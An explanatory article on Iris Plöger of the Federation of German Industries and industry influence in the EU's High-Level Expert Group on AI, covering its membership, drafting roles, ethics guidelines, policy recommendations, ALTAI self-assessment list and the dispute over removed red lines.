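# Iris Plöger and German industry in the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI

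## Plöger's seat in the expert group: what the official records show

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) was a panel of 52 experts that advised the European Commission, the EU's executive body, on AI policy from June 2018 to July 2020. Iris Plöger, one of its members, sat on the executive board of the Federation of German Industries (Bundesverband der Deutschen Industrie, BDI). BDI is the umbrella organisation for German industry associations, and companies belong to it indirectly, through the association for their industry. According to its organisation chart, BDI has a joint Brussels office with BDA, the German employers' confederation.

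Plöger is a lawyer. According to the CV in BDI's *Iris Plöger*, she practised competition and IT law at Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer from 2000 and joined BDI's law department in 2004. She became head of its department for digitalisation and industrial value chains in 2015, head of the department for digitalisation, innovation and healthcare in 2016, and a member of the executive board in April 2017. She had been on the board for about a year when the Commission chose its experts. Falling Walls' *Iris Plöger*, a conference profile from 2025, also lists law, competition and consumer policy among her responsibilities at BDI. It is unclear how many of these she already had in 2018, but digital policy had been her field for three years by then.

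The official papers establish that she was a member and that she attended the first meeting. They contain no statement of hers.

### What the Commission asked of the group

DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, took applications from 9 March to 9 April 2018, according to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a copy of the entry in the Commission's register of expert groups. The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* provided for up to 30 members. The Commission received nearly 500 applications and appointed 52 experts on 14 June, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The Commission counted law, business and consumer protection as relevant competence alongside the technology itself, so a lawyer from a trade association fitted the call.

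The group had to propose ethics guidelines for AI, advise the Commission on future policy, and steer the European AI Alliance, an online forum open to anyone. According to a footnote in the call, nothing the group delivered would bind the Commission to any particular follow-up.

The group could write only voluntary rules, such as guidelines, codes and self-assessments, which companies can ignore without legal penalty. It could also recommend binding rules, meaning laws that an authority or a court can enforce, and the register entry lists helping the Commission prepare legislative proposals among the group's tasks. An industry association's representative could therefore help word the voluntary guidelines and also argue, at an early stage, over whether Europe needed new law at all.

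The group delivered its ethics guidelines and its policy and investment recommendations in the first year. According to its page on the group, the European Commission extended the mandate by a year after June 2019, and the group finished in July 2020 with a self-assessment list and a paper applying its recommendations to three sectors. One of the three was manufacturing, BDI's core sector.

DG CONNECT chose the chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia and a member of SAP's supervisory board. The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) record his appointment and the division of members into two working groups, one for ethics and one for policy and investment. As vice-chairs, Nozha Boujemaa of the French research institute Inria coordinated the guidelines, and Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork coordinated the recommendations.

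Under the rules of procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, all members could comment on each working group's final text before the whole group adopted it, by consensus as far as possible. If consensus failed, a simple majority decided, and members who voted against or abstained could have their reasons annexed. Plöger thus had a formal say on both texts, whichever working group she joined, but her membership does not commit her to every sentence in them. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) states that the group produced the draft "without prejudice to the individual position of its members".

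### Personal expert or BDI's representative

Whose view Plöger gave depends on how the Commission appointed her. The call for applications offered three types of membership. Type A members were individuals appointed in a personal capacity, who had to act independently and in the public interest. Type B members were individuals who represented an interest common to several stakeholders and spoke for a shared policy position, not for a single organisation. Type C members were organisations, which nominated someone to represent them. The application form had a box for trade and business associations under type C.

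The Commission's member list of July 2018, reproduced on a blog as *europa.eu AI* (2018), describes Plöger as "Member of the Executive Board, Federation of German Industries". It does not give anyone's membership type. Her title does not prove that BDI held the seat, because the same list gives Wilhelm Bauer's post as director of a Fraunhofer institute, and Bauer sat in a personal capacity. So did the chair, who is listed with four company posts. Both classifications come from *The role of experts in the decision-making process of the European Union* (Zara, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Padua.

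The closest parallel to Plöger, however, suggests that she was a type C member. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl ran DIGITALEUROPE, the Brussels association of the digital technology industry, and Zara classes her as type C. He also counts only one type B member in the group, which makes it improbable that Plöger was type B. His totals may be unreliable, since they add up to 70 for a group of 52.

Plöger's seat was most likely type C, which would make BDI the member and Plöger its representative. If it was type A, she was obliged to give the Commission her own independent judgement while serving on the board of a federation with a direct interest in the outcome.

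Official records should show in what capacity Plöger sat in the group. The rules required DG CONNECT to publish, in the register of expert groups, which organisations were members, who represented them and what interest they stood for. A declaration of interests in Plöger's name would also suggest that she was a type A member, because the Commission required declarations only from experts who applied in a personal capacity, as Breton (2022) confirmed to the European Parliament in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*. In March 2026 a researcher asked DG CONNECT for every member's declaration and for the selection files. The department missed its extended deadline and then sent three replies with attachments, according to the correspondence published as *AI HLEG Declarations of Interest and internal administrative files*.

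### How many members came from industry

The most-quoted count comes from *No red lines*, by the journalists Klöver and Fanta. They found that 23 of the 52 experts came from companies, or 26, half the group, with lobbying associations included. They also counted four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making, published the English version. Its executive director, Lorena Jaume-Palasí, held a seat in the expert group in 2018.

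Plöger belongs with the associations in this count, though Klöver and Fanta do not name the people they counted. The Commission's list has four people with posts at business associations: Plöger, Bonefeld-Dahl, Pierre Lucas of the technology industries' association Orgalime, and George Sharkov of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance. Klöver and Fanta counted only three, so they must have classed one of the four differently.

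The Commission's own figure is lower. Some members left and were replaced from a reserve list, and Breton put the final group at 50 experts, with 23 from industry, 17 from academia and 10 from civil society and public bodies. Klöver and Fanta also gave the number 23, but for companies alone. Breton defended industry's share by saying that the Commission needed companies of different sizes and sectors. Several members objected to industry's weight while the group was still working.

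### The first meeting

The secretariat recorded Plöger as present in Brussels on 27 June 2018, along with 43 other members. Eight sent apologies. The seven-page minutes name the Commission's officials and the chair but attribute no remark to any ordinary member, using phrases such as "it was suggested" instead.

Some of the recorded remarks concern voluntary and binding rules. Someone asked for a legal framework alongside the ethical one to protect consumers, and the Commission agreed that implementation would have to cover legal protections. In the ethics session, members agreed that the guidelines should support innovation without leading to over-regulation or under-regulation of AI. The policy session produced a call for one set of rules across Europe and for "a reactive approach to regulation and compliance".

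That last phrase fits what trade associations usually want and may have come from BDI, but it could as well have come from DIGITALEUROPE, any of the company members, or an academic worried about red tape. DG CONNECT had assigned the members to small groups in advance and reshuffled them between the two sessions. Each group picked its own moderator and rapporteur, but the minutes omit those names too, so Plöger may have reported for one of the groups that day or said nothing.

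An attendance list proves that a member was present and had the opportunity to speak, but not that the member argued for a position, let alone that the argument changed a text. Minutes without names add the range of opinion in the room, but they tone down the disagreements. Sabine Köszegi, a professor of labour science at TU Wien and a fellow member, described the group's discussions in early 2019 as "intense, difficult and at times emotional", but little of this appears in the official records.

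The record of the September workshop is even weaker evidence. According to the European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018), some experts believed that AI needed no new regulation, only further development of existing law. Others warned that rules might come too early for such a fast-moving technology. But the participants included people from the reserve list, invited outsiders and Commission officials, so these experts may not have been members of the group. The Commission's slides for the day, *First Workshop AI HLEG* (2018), have question marks where the moderators and rapporteurs would be named.

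### Drafting posts in autumn 2018

The papers become more informative in October, when the members split into twelve subgroups to write the two texts. Each subgroup had two rapporteurs, who led the drafting and sent the sections to the Commission's coordinator. The European Commission's slides for the Helsinki meeting of 8 and 9 October, *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), give the rapporteurs by first name only, but they are easy to identify from the member list. "Thomas & Urs", the rapporteurs on red lines (uses of AI to rule out altogether), are the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando. "Cécilia & Ursula", on regulation, are Bonefeld-Dahl and Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC.

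Plöger was the only member of the group named Iris, and she is not among the rapporteurs. The agenda for 8 November, the European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), lists the same pairs of rapporteurs. Twenty-one people held the 24 rapporteur posts. Including the chair and the two vice-chairs, 24 members had a named office in the drafting, and Plöger was among the majority who had none.

German industry was better placed than this suggests. Five other members worked for German companies, and three of them were rapporteurs.

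| Member | Employer in July 2018 | First meeting | Rapporteur in autumn 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urs Bergmann | Zalando | present | red lines |
| Markus Noga | SAP | present | funding and investment |
| Christoph Peylo | Bosch | present | none |
| Iris Plöger | BDI | present | none |
| Saskia Steinacker | Bayer | present | checklist and use cases |
| Reinhard Stolle | BMW | apologies | none |

These five each worked for a single firm, and nothing in the meeting papers suggests that they coordinated with BDI or followed its positions. Bergmann's task was to help define what nobody should do with AI, which is a reason not to treat the five as a bloc. DIGITALEUROPE was the only industry association with a drafting post on regulation.

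Plöger was expected to help with the writing despite having no title. At the November meeting, the chairs asked for more written contributions and told members that everyone should join the core writing teams of two subgroups and could follow others passively. The instruction is in the slides for that day, a second European Commission document titled *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), which do not list the teams. Plöger should therefore have worked on two sections, but the papers do not show which two, or whether they were for the guidelines, the recommendations or one of each.

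The subgroups on red lines and on regulation met at the same hour in both October and November, so no member could sit through both. A member interested in where voluntary principles should end and binding law begin had to choose between them. The agenda for the December workshop, the European Commission's *AI HLEG Workshop* (2018), does not show which one Plöger chose, because it names no member except the chair.

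The working drafts may be better evidence of who wrote what. Rapporteurs had to keep the latest versions on CircaBC, the Commission's document-sharing platform. Under the group's rules, its deliberations were confidential unless a majority of members and DG CONNECT agreed to make them public.

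## What the group's three documents say about voluntary and binding rules

The group published its Ethics Guidelines in April 2019, its Policy Recommendations in June 2019 and the final version of its self-assessment list, ALTAI, in July 2020. The Guidelines and ALTAI are voluntary. The Policy Recommendations advise the EU and its member states on what should be law. The group wanted bans on a few uses of AI and asked governments to consider legal duties for riskier uses. These are positions of the whole group, and none of the three texts attributes a sentence to Plöger or BDI.

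### Lawful, ethical and robust AI

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) start by defining trustworthy AI as lawful, meaning it respects all applicable laws; ethical, meaning it respects ethical principles and values; and robust, both technically and in its social environment. A system that breaks no law can still fall short if it manipulates its users or fails in conditions its developers never tested.

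The group gave guidance only on the ethical and robust parts. It assumed that developers and users of AI would obey the law but did not explain what the law required of them. The European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* repeats the group's disclaimer that nothing in the Guidelines is legal advice or creates legal obligations towards third parties.

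The Guidelines are voluntary and leave the law aside, but the group wrote that they were no substitute for regulation and should not deter anyone from introducing it. It recalled that everyone must comply with laws "whether applicable today or adopted in the future", and conceded that law sometimes lags behind technology. The final version covers existing legislation in more depth than the December 2018 draft did, according to Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a post on a law firm's blog. The group received more than 500 comments on the draft between the two versions.

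The group derived four ethical principles from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. The last means that people can find out what a system does and, as far as possible, why it produced a given result. From these principles the group developed seven requirements:

- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone properly supervises the system.
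- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data, looks after the quality and integrity of its data, and controls access to them.
- Transparency: the organisation can trace and explain the system's decisions, and people know that they are dealing with AI and what its limits are.
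- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the developer avoids unfair bias, makes the system accessible to people with disabilities and involves those it affects.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system is sustainable, and its developer considers the effects on society, future generations and other living beings.
- Accountability: someone answers for the system and its results, auditors can examine it, and people can obtain redress.

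Parts of this list already had legal force in 2019. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covered much of the privacy requirement, and EU directives prohibited several kinds of discrimination at work. Companies had to comply with these laws whether or not they followed the Guidelines. Measuring a model's energy use, or inviting the people it affects to help design it, was mostly voluntary.

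The Guidelines say that if two requirements conflict and no ethically acceptable compromise exists, the system should not go ahead in that form. Even this passage, the strictest, leaves the decision to the company, and no authority checks whether the system goes ahead anyway. The Guidelines also contain no prohibitions. After the red lines were deleted, citizen scoring and lethal autonomous weapons remained only as examples of critical concerns.

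### Plöger's name on the Guidelines

The Guidelines list Plöger as a member and state that the listed members support the overall framework but "do not necessarily agree with every single statement". Her listing is therefore evidence that she accepted the three-part definition and the seven requirements as a package, but not that she agreed with any particular sentence. The published Guidelines have no annex explaining members' dissents, so readers cannot tell from them what she would have worded differently.

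Members with very different aims could sign on these terms. In ANEC's *AI ethic guidance a first step*, the consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC and the digital rights organisation Access Now, all members of the group, supported the Guidelines but stressed that they could only be a first step. DIGITALEUROPE's Bonefeld-Dahl called the result "a breakthrough" and praised "a piloting approach to policy making" in the organisation's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019). Plöger could have held either view and still signed.

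### Regulation in the Policy Recommendations

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* contains 33 recommendations in eight chapters, addressed to the EU institutions and the member states. Most chapters cover subjects such as skills, data, research and funding. In the chapter on governance and regulation, the group came closest to saying where voluntary practice should end.

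The group proposed a risk-based approach there, in which duties grow with the harm that a use of AI could do. It wanted to consider both the likelihood and the severity of harm, to society as well as to individuals. For unacceptable or very serious risks, it recommended precaution, so that authorities could act while the evidence was still uncertain. It left democratic debate to determine which risks are unacceptable. In *The Ethics Guidelines*, FERMA, the federation of European risk management associations, lists a risk-based framework among the recommendations that matter most to companies.

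The group recommended that, before writing new law, the EU systematically map its existing laws that bear on AI, including those on liability, consumer protection, data protection, discrimination, cybersecurity and competition. For each law, officials would examine whether AI undermined its purpose, whether authorities could still monitor and enforce it, and whether it supported the ethical requirements. Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reported the mapping as part of the risk-based approach. Members who disagreed about new law could all support the mapping, because it could show either that existing law was good enough or that there were gaps to fill.

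The group also warned against unnecessarily prescriptive regulation. It preferred rules that set principles and outcomes, backed by monitoring and enforcement, because the technology changes quickly. *An EU Approach to AI*, from the Dublin policy institute IIEA, presents this as a choice between principles and prescription.

Whether a rule is prescriptive is a separate question from whether it is binding. A law could require a machine to detect people reliably and leave the method to the manufacturer, or it could specify the number and type of cameras. Both laws would be binding, but only the second would be prescriptive. The warning against prescriptive rules therefore concerns how to write a law. A trade association can quote it against detailed rules, but it does not show that the group wanted companies to regulate themselves.

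In the same chapter, in fact, the group asked governments to consider new legal duties for private companies. The duties would apply to AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives, for instance by interfering with their fundamental rights, and to safety-critical systems. They included:

- a compulsory assessment of whether the system is trustworthy, including its effect on fundamental rights
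- requirements for traceability, auditing and oversight before the system goes into use
- procedures that give people effective redress when something goes wrong

The first of these would turn something very like the group's own voluntary questionnaire into a legal obligation. *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, from the British technology industry's association, techUK, points to a tension with the idea of a voluntary toolkit and describes many of the recommendations as so broad that readers could interpret them in several ways. The word "consider" is an example, since members who wanted the duties could read it as a first step towards them and those who opposed them could read it as no commitment at all.

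The group took firmer positions on a few uses of AI, mostly in other chapters. Smart Cities Dive reported that it recommended a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals and strict rules for surveillance in the name of national security. It opposed giving AI systems or robots legal personality. According to JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019), it also proposed "mandatory self-identification", which would require anyone deploying an AI system to disclose that the system is not human. Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* lists lethal weapons among the uses the experts spoke out against. The group wanted limits, with narrow exceptions, on biometric recognition such as identifying faces or reading emotions.

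Few of these proposals would have cost manufacturers much. Mass scoring, state surveillance and weapons are far from the ordinary business of most companies in BDI's member associations, so an industry representative could accept a ban on them fairly easily. The possible duties for safety-critical systems would have been harder to accept, because many machines, vehicles and plants contain such systems. The group's recommendation was only to "consider" these duties.

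It also recommended using public procurement, which falls between voluntary practice and law. If public authorities bought only AI that met the group's standard, suppliers would have to comply to win contracts, even though no statute required it. The industry association techUK welcomed the use of procurement.

The Recommendations themselves are not binding, as Inside Privacy's *Two New Developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* pointed out. Access Now, whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi was a member of the group, was dissatisfied partly for that reason. In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, it acknowledged steps towards addressing some of the most pressing concerns but found that the text fell short of what was needed to enforce human rights, and it called for concrete policies instead.

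### From the 2019 list to ALTAI

The Ethics Guidelines of April 2019 ended with a first version of the assessment list, which turned the seven requirements into questions for developers and users. Bonefeld-Dahl was co-rapporteur for the list, so an industry association helped lead the drafting of the group's main voluntary tool.

The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. More than 300 organisations had expressed interest by the time it began, according to the International Institute of Communications' *European Commission embarks on pilot phase in AI ethics* (2019). They could complete an online survey, volunteer for an in-depth interview or post their experience on the European AI Alliance. By early October the group had over 100 completed questionnaires and was planning 50 interviews, according to the European Commission's *News from the AI HLEG* (2019). DataEthics' *New Assessment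 List for Trustworthy AI* confirms that the group held 50 interviews with selected companies, and mentions separate questionnaires for technical and non-technical participants.

The usual figure for the whole pilot, more than 350 stakeholders, covers all three routes. It does not mean that 350 organisations applied the list to a working AI system from start to finish. The participants had volunteered, so they were probably more interested in AI ethics than the average company.

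Only the list was open to revision. FERMA told its members that the group would not review the principles and requirements, but that the pilot would be "central to determining the approach to regulation". It said the Commission intended to be cautious, with proportionate, flexible rules for each sector. Companies that took part in the pilot were therefore both helping to improve a voluntary questionnaire and giving the Commission evidence about whether to legislate.

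According to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, participants found that the 2019 list's feasibility, content, structure, and relation to existing rules and best practices needed work. The group shortened the list, removed duplicate questions and cut adjectives that were open to interpretation. It added jumps so that users can skip questions that do not apply to them. It also separated legal obligations from recommendations more clearly, which suggests that some companies had been unable to tell whether a question in the 2019 list concerned an existing duty or a voluntary recommendation.

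The group presented the result, ALTAI, on 17 July 2020 as a document and a prototype web tool, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. Organisations may select the parts that suit their system and add others "as they see fit". This makes the list usable in both hospitals and steelworks, but it also lets a company skip questions it would answer badly.

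### A machine that stops for people

Suppose a manufacturer equips a robot arm with cameras and a trained model that stops the arm when a worker comes near. As Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains, the company first assesses fundamental rights, then turns to the seven requirements. The questions on discrimination and data protection matter far more here than those on freedom of expression, because the cameras film employees and the model may recognise a person in a wheelchair less reliably than someone walking.

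The manufacturer then has to answer questions about what kind of human oversight it has. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision, which is impossible if the arm has to stop within a fraction of a second. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system as it runs and can step in. A human in command decides whether and when to use the system. The manufacturer would probably put a shift supervisor on the loop and a plant manager in command.

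The table paraphrases some of ALTAI's questions on oversight and robustness. The answers are invented, and the last column shows what a conscientious company would do next.

| Question | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Have the people who oversee the system had specific training? | No | Train the supervisors before the arm goes into service |
| Is there a stop button or another safe way to abort? | Yes | No change needed |
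| Does the system go on learning in use? | No | Skip the questions about continual learning |
| Could low accuracy have damaging consequences? | Yes | Check the training data, monitor accuracy and tell the workers what to expect |
| Is there a duplicate or parallel system in case of a fault? | No | Add a conventional sensor, such as a light curtain |
| Is there a procedure for results with low confidence? | The arm slows down | Make the arm stop whenever the model is unsure |
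| Is there a way to tell when a change calls for a new safety review? | No | Require one after every update of the model |

Going through the questions could prevent an accident. The missing second sensor is a serious weakness, and an engineer who had tested the cameras only in good light might not have thought of it. But ALTAI contains no threshold for how safe the system must be. If the model misses one approach in 10,000 and workers approach the arm 200 times a day, it will miss someone about every 50 days on average. The company has to decide for itself whether that is acceptable.

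The company can also record all the weak answers, change nothing and start the arm. It does not have to send the form to anyone. No authority reviews it, and the company faces no fine for a bad answer or for never opening the list.

The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive, which was in force when ALTAI appeared, still applied to the machine itself. It required most machines to have an emergency stop, so the law already covered the stop button in the table. It also required control systems not to create a hazard when they failed, set stricter approval procedures for protective devices that detect people, and obliged member states to penalise infringements. It had no comparably specific rule on logging what the model detected before an accident, or on how well a supervisor must understand why the model missed someone.

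The pilot had shown a similar gap well beyond machinery. The Commission reported in its White Paper of February 2020 that, according to the feedback, existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. In the same paper, published five months before the group presented ALTAI, the Commission proposed legal requirements for high-risk AI.

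## Members' accounts of industry's influence on the guidelines

Several members criticised the Ethics Guidelines publicly as soon as the group had finished them, and some blamed industry for what was missing. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was the sharpest critic. Ursula Pachl, deputy director general of the consumer organisation BEUC, made similar complaints and named one industry member, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of DIGITALEUROPE. The published accounts of their criticism do not mention Iris Plöger or BDI.

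### The proposed red lines

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann of Zalando originally had the task of defining the red lines. They held several workshops and drew up a list. Klöver and Fanta give part of it, and Hegemann (2019), in *Eine Frage der Ethik*, an article for the German news site ZEIT ONLINE, gives more. The two men wanted to rule out:

- autonomous weapons, including research on them
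- states using AI to score their citizens
- automatic identification of people, for example by facial recognition, whether by public or private bodies
- AI systems that hide the fact that they are AI
- artificial consciousness, meaning a system that might have feelings
- systems that make ethical decisions by themselves and act without human control
- decisions that even experts cannot trace

According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed from the whole document. Pachl said that industry members, Bonefeld-Dahl most of all, had been keen to play down the risks of AI, and that Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. Pachl also objected that SAP was in effect represented three times, by its employee Markus Noga, DIGITALEUROPE and the group's chair, while no academic specialist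 in data protection had a seat.

Metzinger and Pachl were members and could report first-hand, but both had lost the argument and neither was neutral. Pachl's organisation, BEUC, wanted stronger consumer law. Metzinger represented the 850 universities of the European University Association, according to Metzinger and Coeckelbergh's *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, and he wanted universities to take over the debate. In slides for a European Parliament event in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) proposed spending 12.5% of the investment on a European ethics hub and a network across all European universities.

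Other members supported parts of the account. In Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, Fanny Hidvegi and her colleague Daniel Leufer wrote that the group's composition had given "out-sized influence to industry concerns", and they asked the Commission to set red lines itself. They also wrote that business had a majority, although by the highest count it had half the seats. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, a press investigation, reported that Access Now itself took money from technology companies. *A human-centric approach to AI*, from DataEthics, whose co-founder sat in the group, confirms that members had considered red lines from the start and that the published concerns were "very general".

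Bonefeld-Dahl is the only industry member the critics accused by name. The phrase "numerous industry representatives" in Klöver and Fanta's article could include Plöger, but taken literally it could also include Bergmann, who worked for a company and helped write the red lines. Hegemann and Access Now do not name Plöger or BDI either. These accounts do not show whether she opposed the red lines, supported them or stayed out of the dispute.

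### What changed between the drafts

The group dropped the heading "red lines" months before it finished the Guidelines. It still had a subgroup of that name on 8 November 2018. According to the law firm Freshfields' blog post *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a leaked early draft listed uses of AI that "should not happen on EU-territory". The group's public draft of 18 December, *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, used the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI". In it, the group wrote that its members had not agreed on how far the listed uses were a concern, and asked the public for comments.

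The public heading was therefore probably decided in the six weeks between those two dates, before the consultation opened. The best-known evidence of industry's wishes is a comment Microsoft submitted to that consultation, which Tom Simonite reported for WIRED in *How Tech Companies Are Shaping the Rules Governing AI*, reposted on a blog as *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021). Microsoft, which had no seat of its own but belonged to DIGITALEUROPE, said the group was right to speak of "concerns" and not of "red lines". The comment shows that the new wording suited Microsoft, but it cannot have caused the change, because Microsoft was responding to the published draft.

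Most of the proposed red lines survived as subjects in both the December draft and the April Guidelines, but with a weaker status.

| Proposed red line | Draft of December 2018 | Guidelines of April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | A concern, with support for the European Parliament's call for a binding position | A concern, with the same support |
| Citizen scoring by states | A concern, plus a sentence ruling out systematic scoring by government | A concern |
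| Automatic identification | A concern where neither law nor core values clearly justify it | A concern |
| Covert AI | A concern, with a duty on developers and users to make people aware | A concern, and part of the transparency requirement |
| Artificial consciousness | An example of a disputed long-term concern | An example in a footnote |
| Untraceable decisions | Covered by the principle of explicability | Covered by the same principle |

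The clearest loss between the December draft and the final version in April is a sentence on scoring. In the draft's chapter on fundamental rights, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had written that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government", which came close to a red line. However, the group also extended the draft's warning about large-scale moral scoring by public authorities to cover private actors. It is hard to see why industry members would have accepted that addition if they controlled the wording.

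The group also dropped a plan for worked examples. The December draft promised assessment lists for four uses of AI: medical diagnosis and treatment, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. The Guidelines have one general list instead. In a passage of his newspaper article quoted by Haggstrom (2019) in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Metzinger counted the case studies among the things that had been "destroyed". Dropping the examples made the text less specific for carmakers and insurers, but they would also have been the easiest thing to cut for a group short of time.

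The rule against proceeding when no trade-off is ethically acceptable partly replaced the red lines. In his slides of March 2019, Metzinger mentions such situations directly after stating that no non-negotiable red lines were left. A red line on facial recognition would have decided the question in advance for every company, but under the general rule a company may conclude that its own trade-off is acceptable.

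The comparison supports Metzinger's account of how the text changed, but it does not show who requested each change, because the drafts do not have names beside the edits.

### Two academics and the long-term risks

Academics, not industry, reportedly forced the other major cut, which removed the December draft's subsection on longer-term concerns. The group had described this subsection as highly controversial. Its examples were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that make moral judgements and act on them by themselves) and AI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. The draft argued that such systems might be very unlikely, but could do so much damage that Europe should spend something on reducing the uncertainty. A footnote warned that conscious machines could suffer in large numbers.

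According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if these concerns stayed in. They report that the section disappeared except for a footnote. This slightly overstates the cut, because the Guidelines kept a short paragraph recommending regular assessment of long-term concerns. The specific examples moved to a footnote, where the group added that many members considered them unrealistic. Haggstrom, who worked with Metzinger on some passages towards the end, wrote that none of their joint work made it into the final version.

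The episode complicates the case against industry. The group aimed for consensus, and two people who credibly threatened to resign could apparently get a section cut. Industry members would therefore not have needed half the seats to remove the red lines, so their share of seats does not show whether they did. Klöver and Fanta mention that Floridi had recently been willing to advise Google on its ethics board, but they do not claim that Google had any part in his objection.

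Academics also had a traceable influence on the guidelines. The December draft took its five ethical principles from AI4People, a project whose 2018 paper lists Floridi as first author and Dignum as a co-author. The group later dropped "do good" as a separate principle, leaving four. The text cannot be traced to an industry paper in the same way.

### The reply from industry, and Metzinger's praise

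When WIRED asked Bonefeld-Dahl about the charge of bias, she said the group's work had been balanced and had not tilted towards industry. In the statement DIGITALEUROPE published with the Guidelines in April 2019, she stressed the members' varied backgrounds and said they had worked hard to find consensus. She wanted companies and public bodies to try the assessment list so that policymakers could avoid "unforeseen consequences". She did not discuss the red lines in that statement.

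When the group published its Policy Recommendations in June, DIGITALEUROPE (2019) wrote that it disagreed with some of them, without specifying which, but fully supported the overall approach. It praised several recommendations, including regulation based on principles, risk and existing law, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under an authority's supervision. It did not praise the possible new legal duties for companies. Bonefeld-Dahl had been co-rapporteur for the chapter that contained those duties, so even a rapporteur from industry evidently did not get everything her association wanted.

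The German digital association Bitkom, a member of DIGITALEUROPE, also welcomed the Guidelines. Its president, Achim Berg, said they should be the basis for all companies developing and using AI in Europe (Bitkom, 2019). The Guidelines were voluntary, and praise from an association other than BDI is not evidence of what Plöger thought.

In his newspaper article *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger called the Guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world on the subject. He thought their basis in European fundamental rights was excellent. Yet he also called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", in extracts reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, and dismissed "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy. By July 2021 he was warmer about the strategy.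 He told the German university magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021) that Europe's basic idea was exactly right, since ethically trustworthy technology could set Europe apart from American and Chinese competitors.

### Studies of the group

Scholars have had difficulty checking these competing accounts. Zara used a single descriptive case study to study whether, when and how expert groups influence EU policy. He worked mainly from official documents and earlier research, and explained that interviews with officials are very hard to conduct because the meetings are secret. This method can trace an idea from the group's papers into later policy, but it cannot establish which member persuaded the others.

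Molavi (2019) questioned the group's diversity and argued that Europe needed effective red lines. Molavi also proposed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an alternative framework and criticized the Guidelines as weak on enforcement. The article contains no new first-hand account of how the group came to drop its red lines.

Nathalie Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission, so she was better placed to observe the negotiations, but she also had a stake in the reputation of the process. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) presents the Guidelines as a step towards a suitable governance framework.

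The charge against industry has since become part of a larger argument about lobbying. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, describes the expert group as dominated by industry and as a channel for Big Tech's influence. Big Tech consists mainly of American companies, whose interests may differ from those of German manufacturers.

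### Ethics washing

Metzinger called what he had seen "ethics washing". His slides define it as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid, deter or replace regulation. Times Higher Education reported that he gave university leaders much the same definition and described ethics washing as an industry in itself. His examples included a Facebook-funded AI ethics institute in Munich and the guidelines that companies such as Google and SAP had written for themselves. He also accused politicians of ethics washing.

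By this definition, even a good text can serve ethics washing if the debate about it holds off legislation. Metzinger could therefore praise the Guidelines and still use the term. He wanted binding, enforceable rules with full democratic legitimacy.

Klöver and Fanta reported that the group paused its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared the Guidelines would not be ready in time. They thought the pause served DIGITALEUROPE and its companies well. The preliminary talks had already become heated, and DIGITALEUROPE saw little need for stricter laws. But proving ethics washing would require evidence that somebody prolonged the ethics debate on purpose. Metzinger's published account gives his judgement of industry's motives, but no document or remark that would confirm it.

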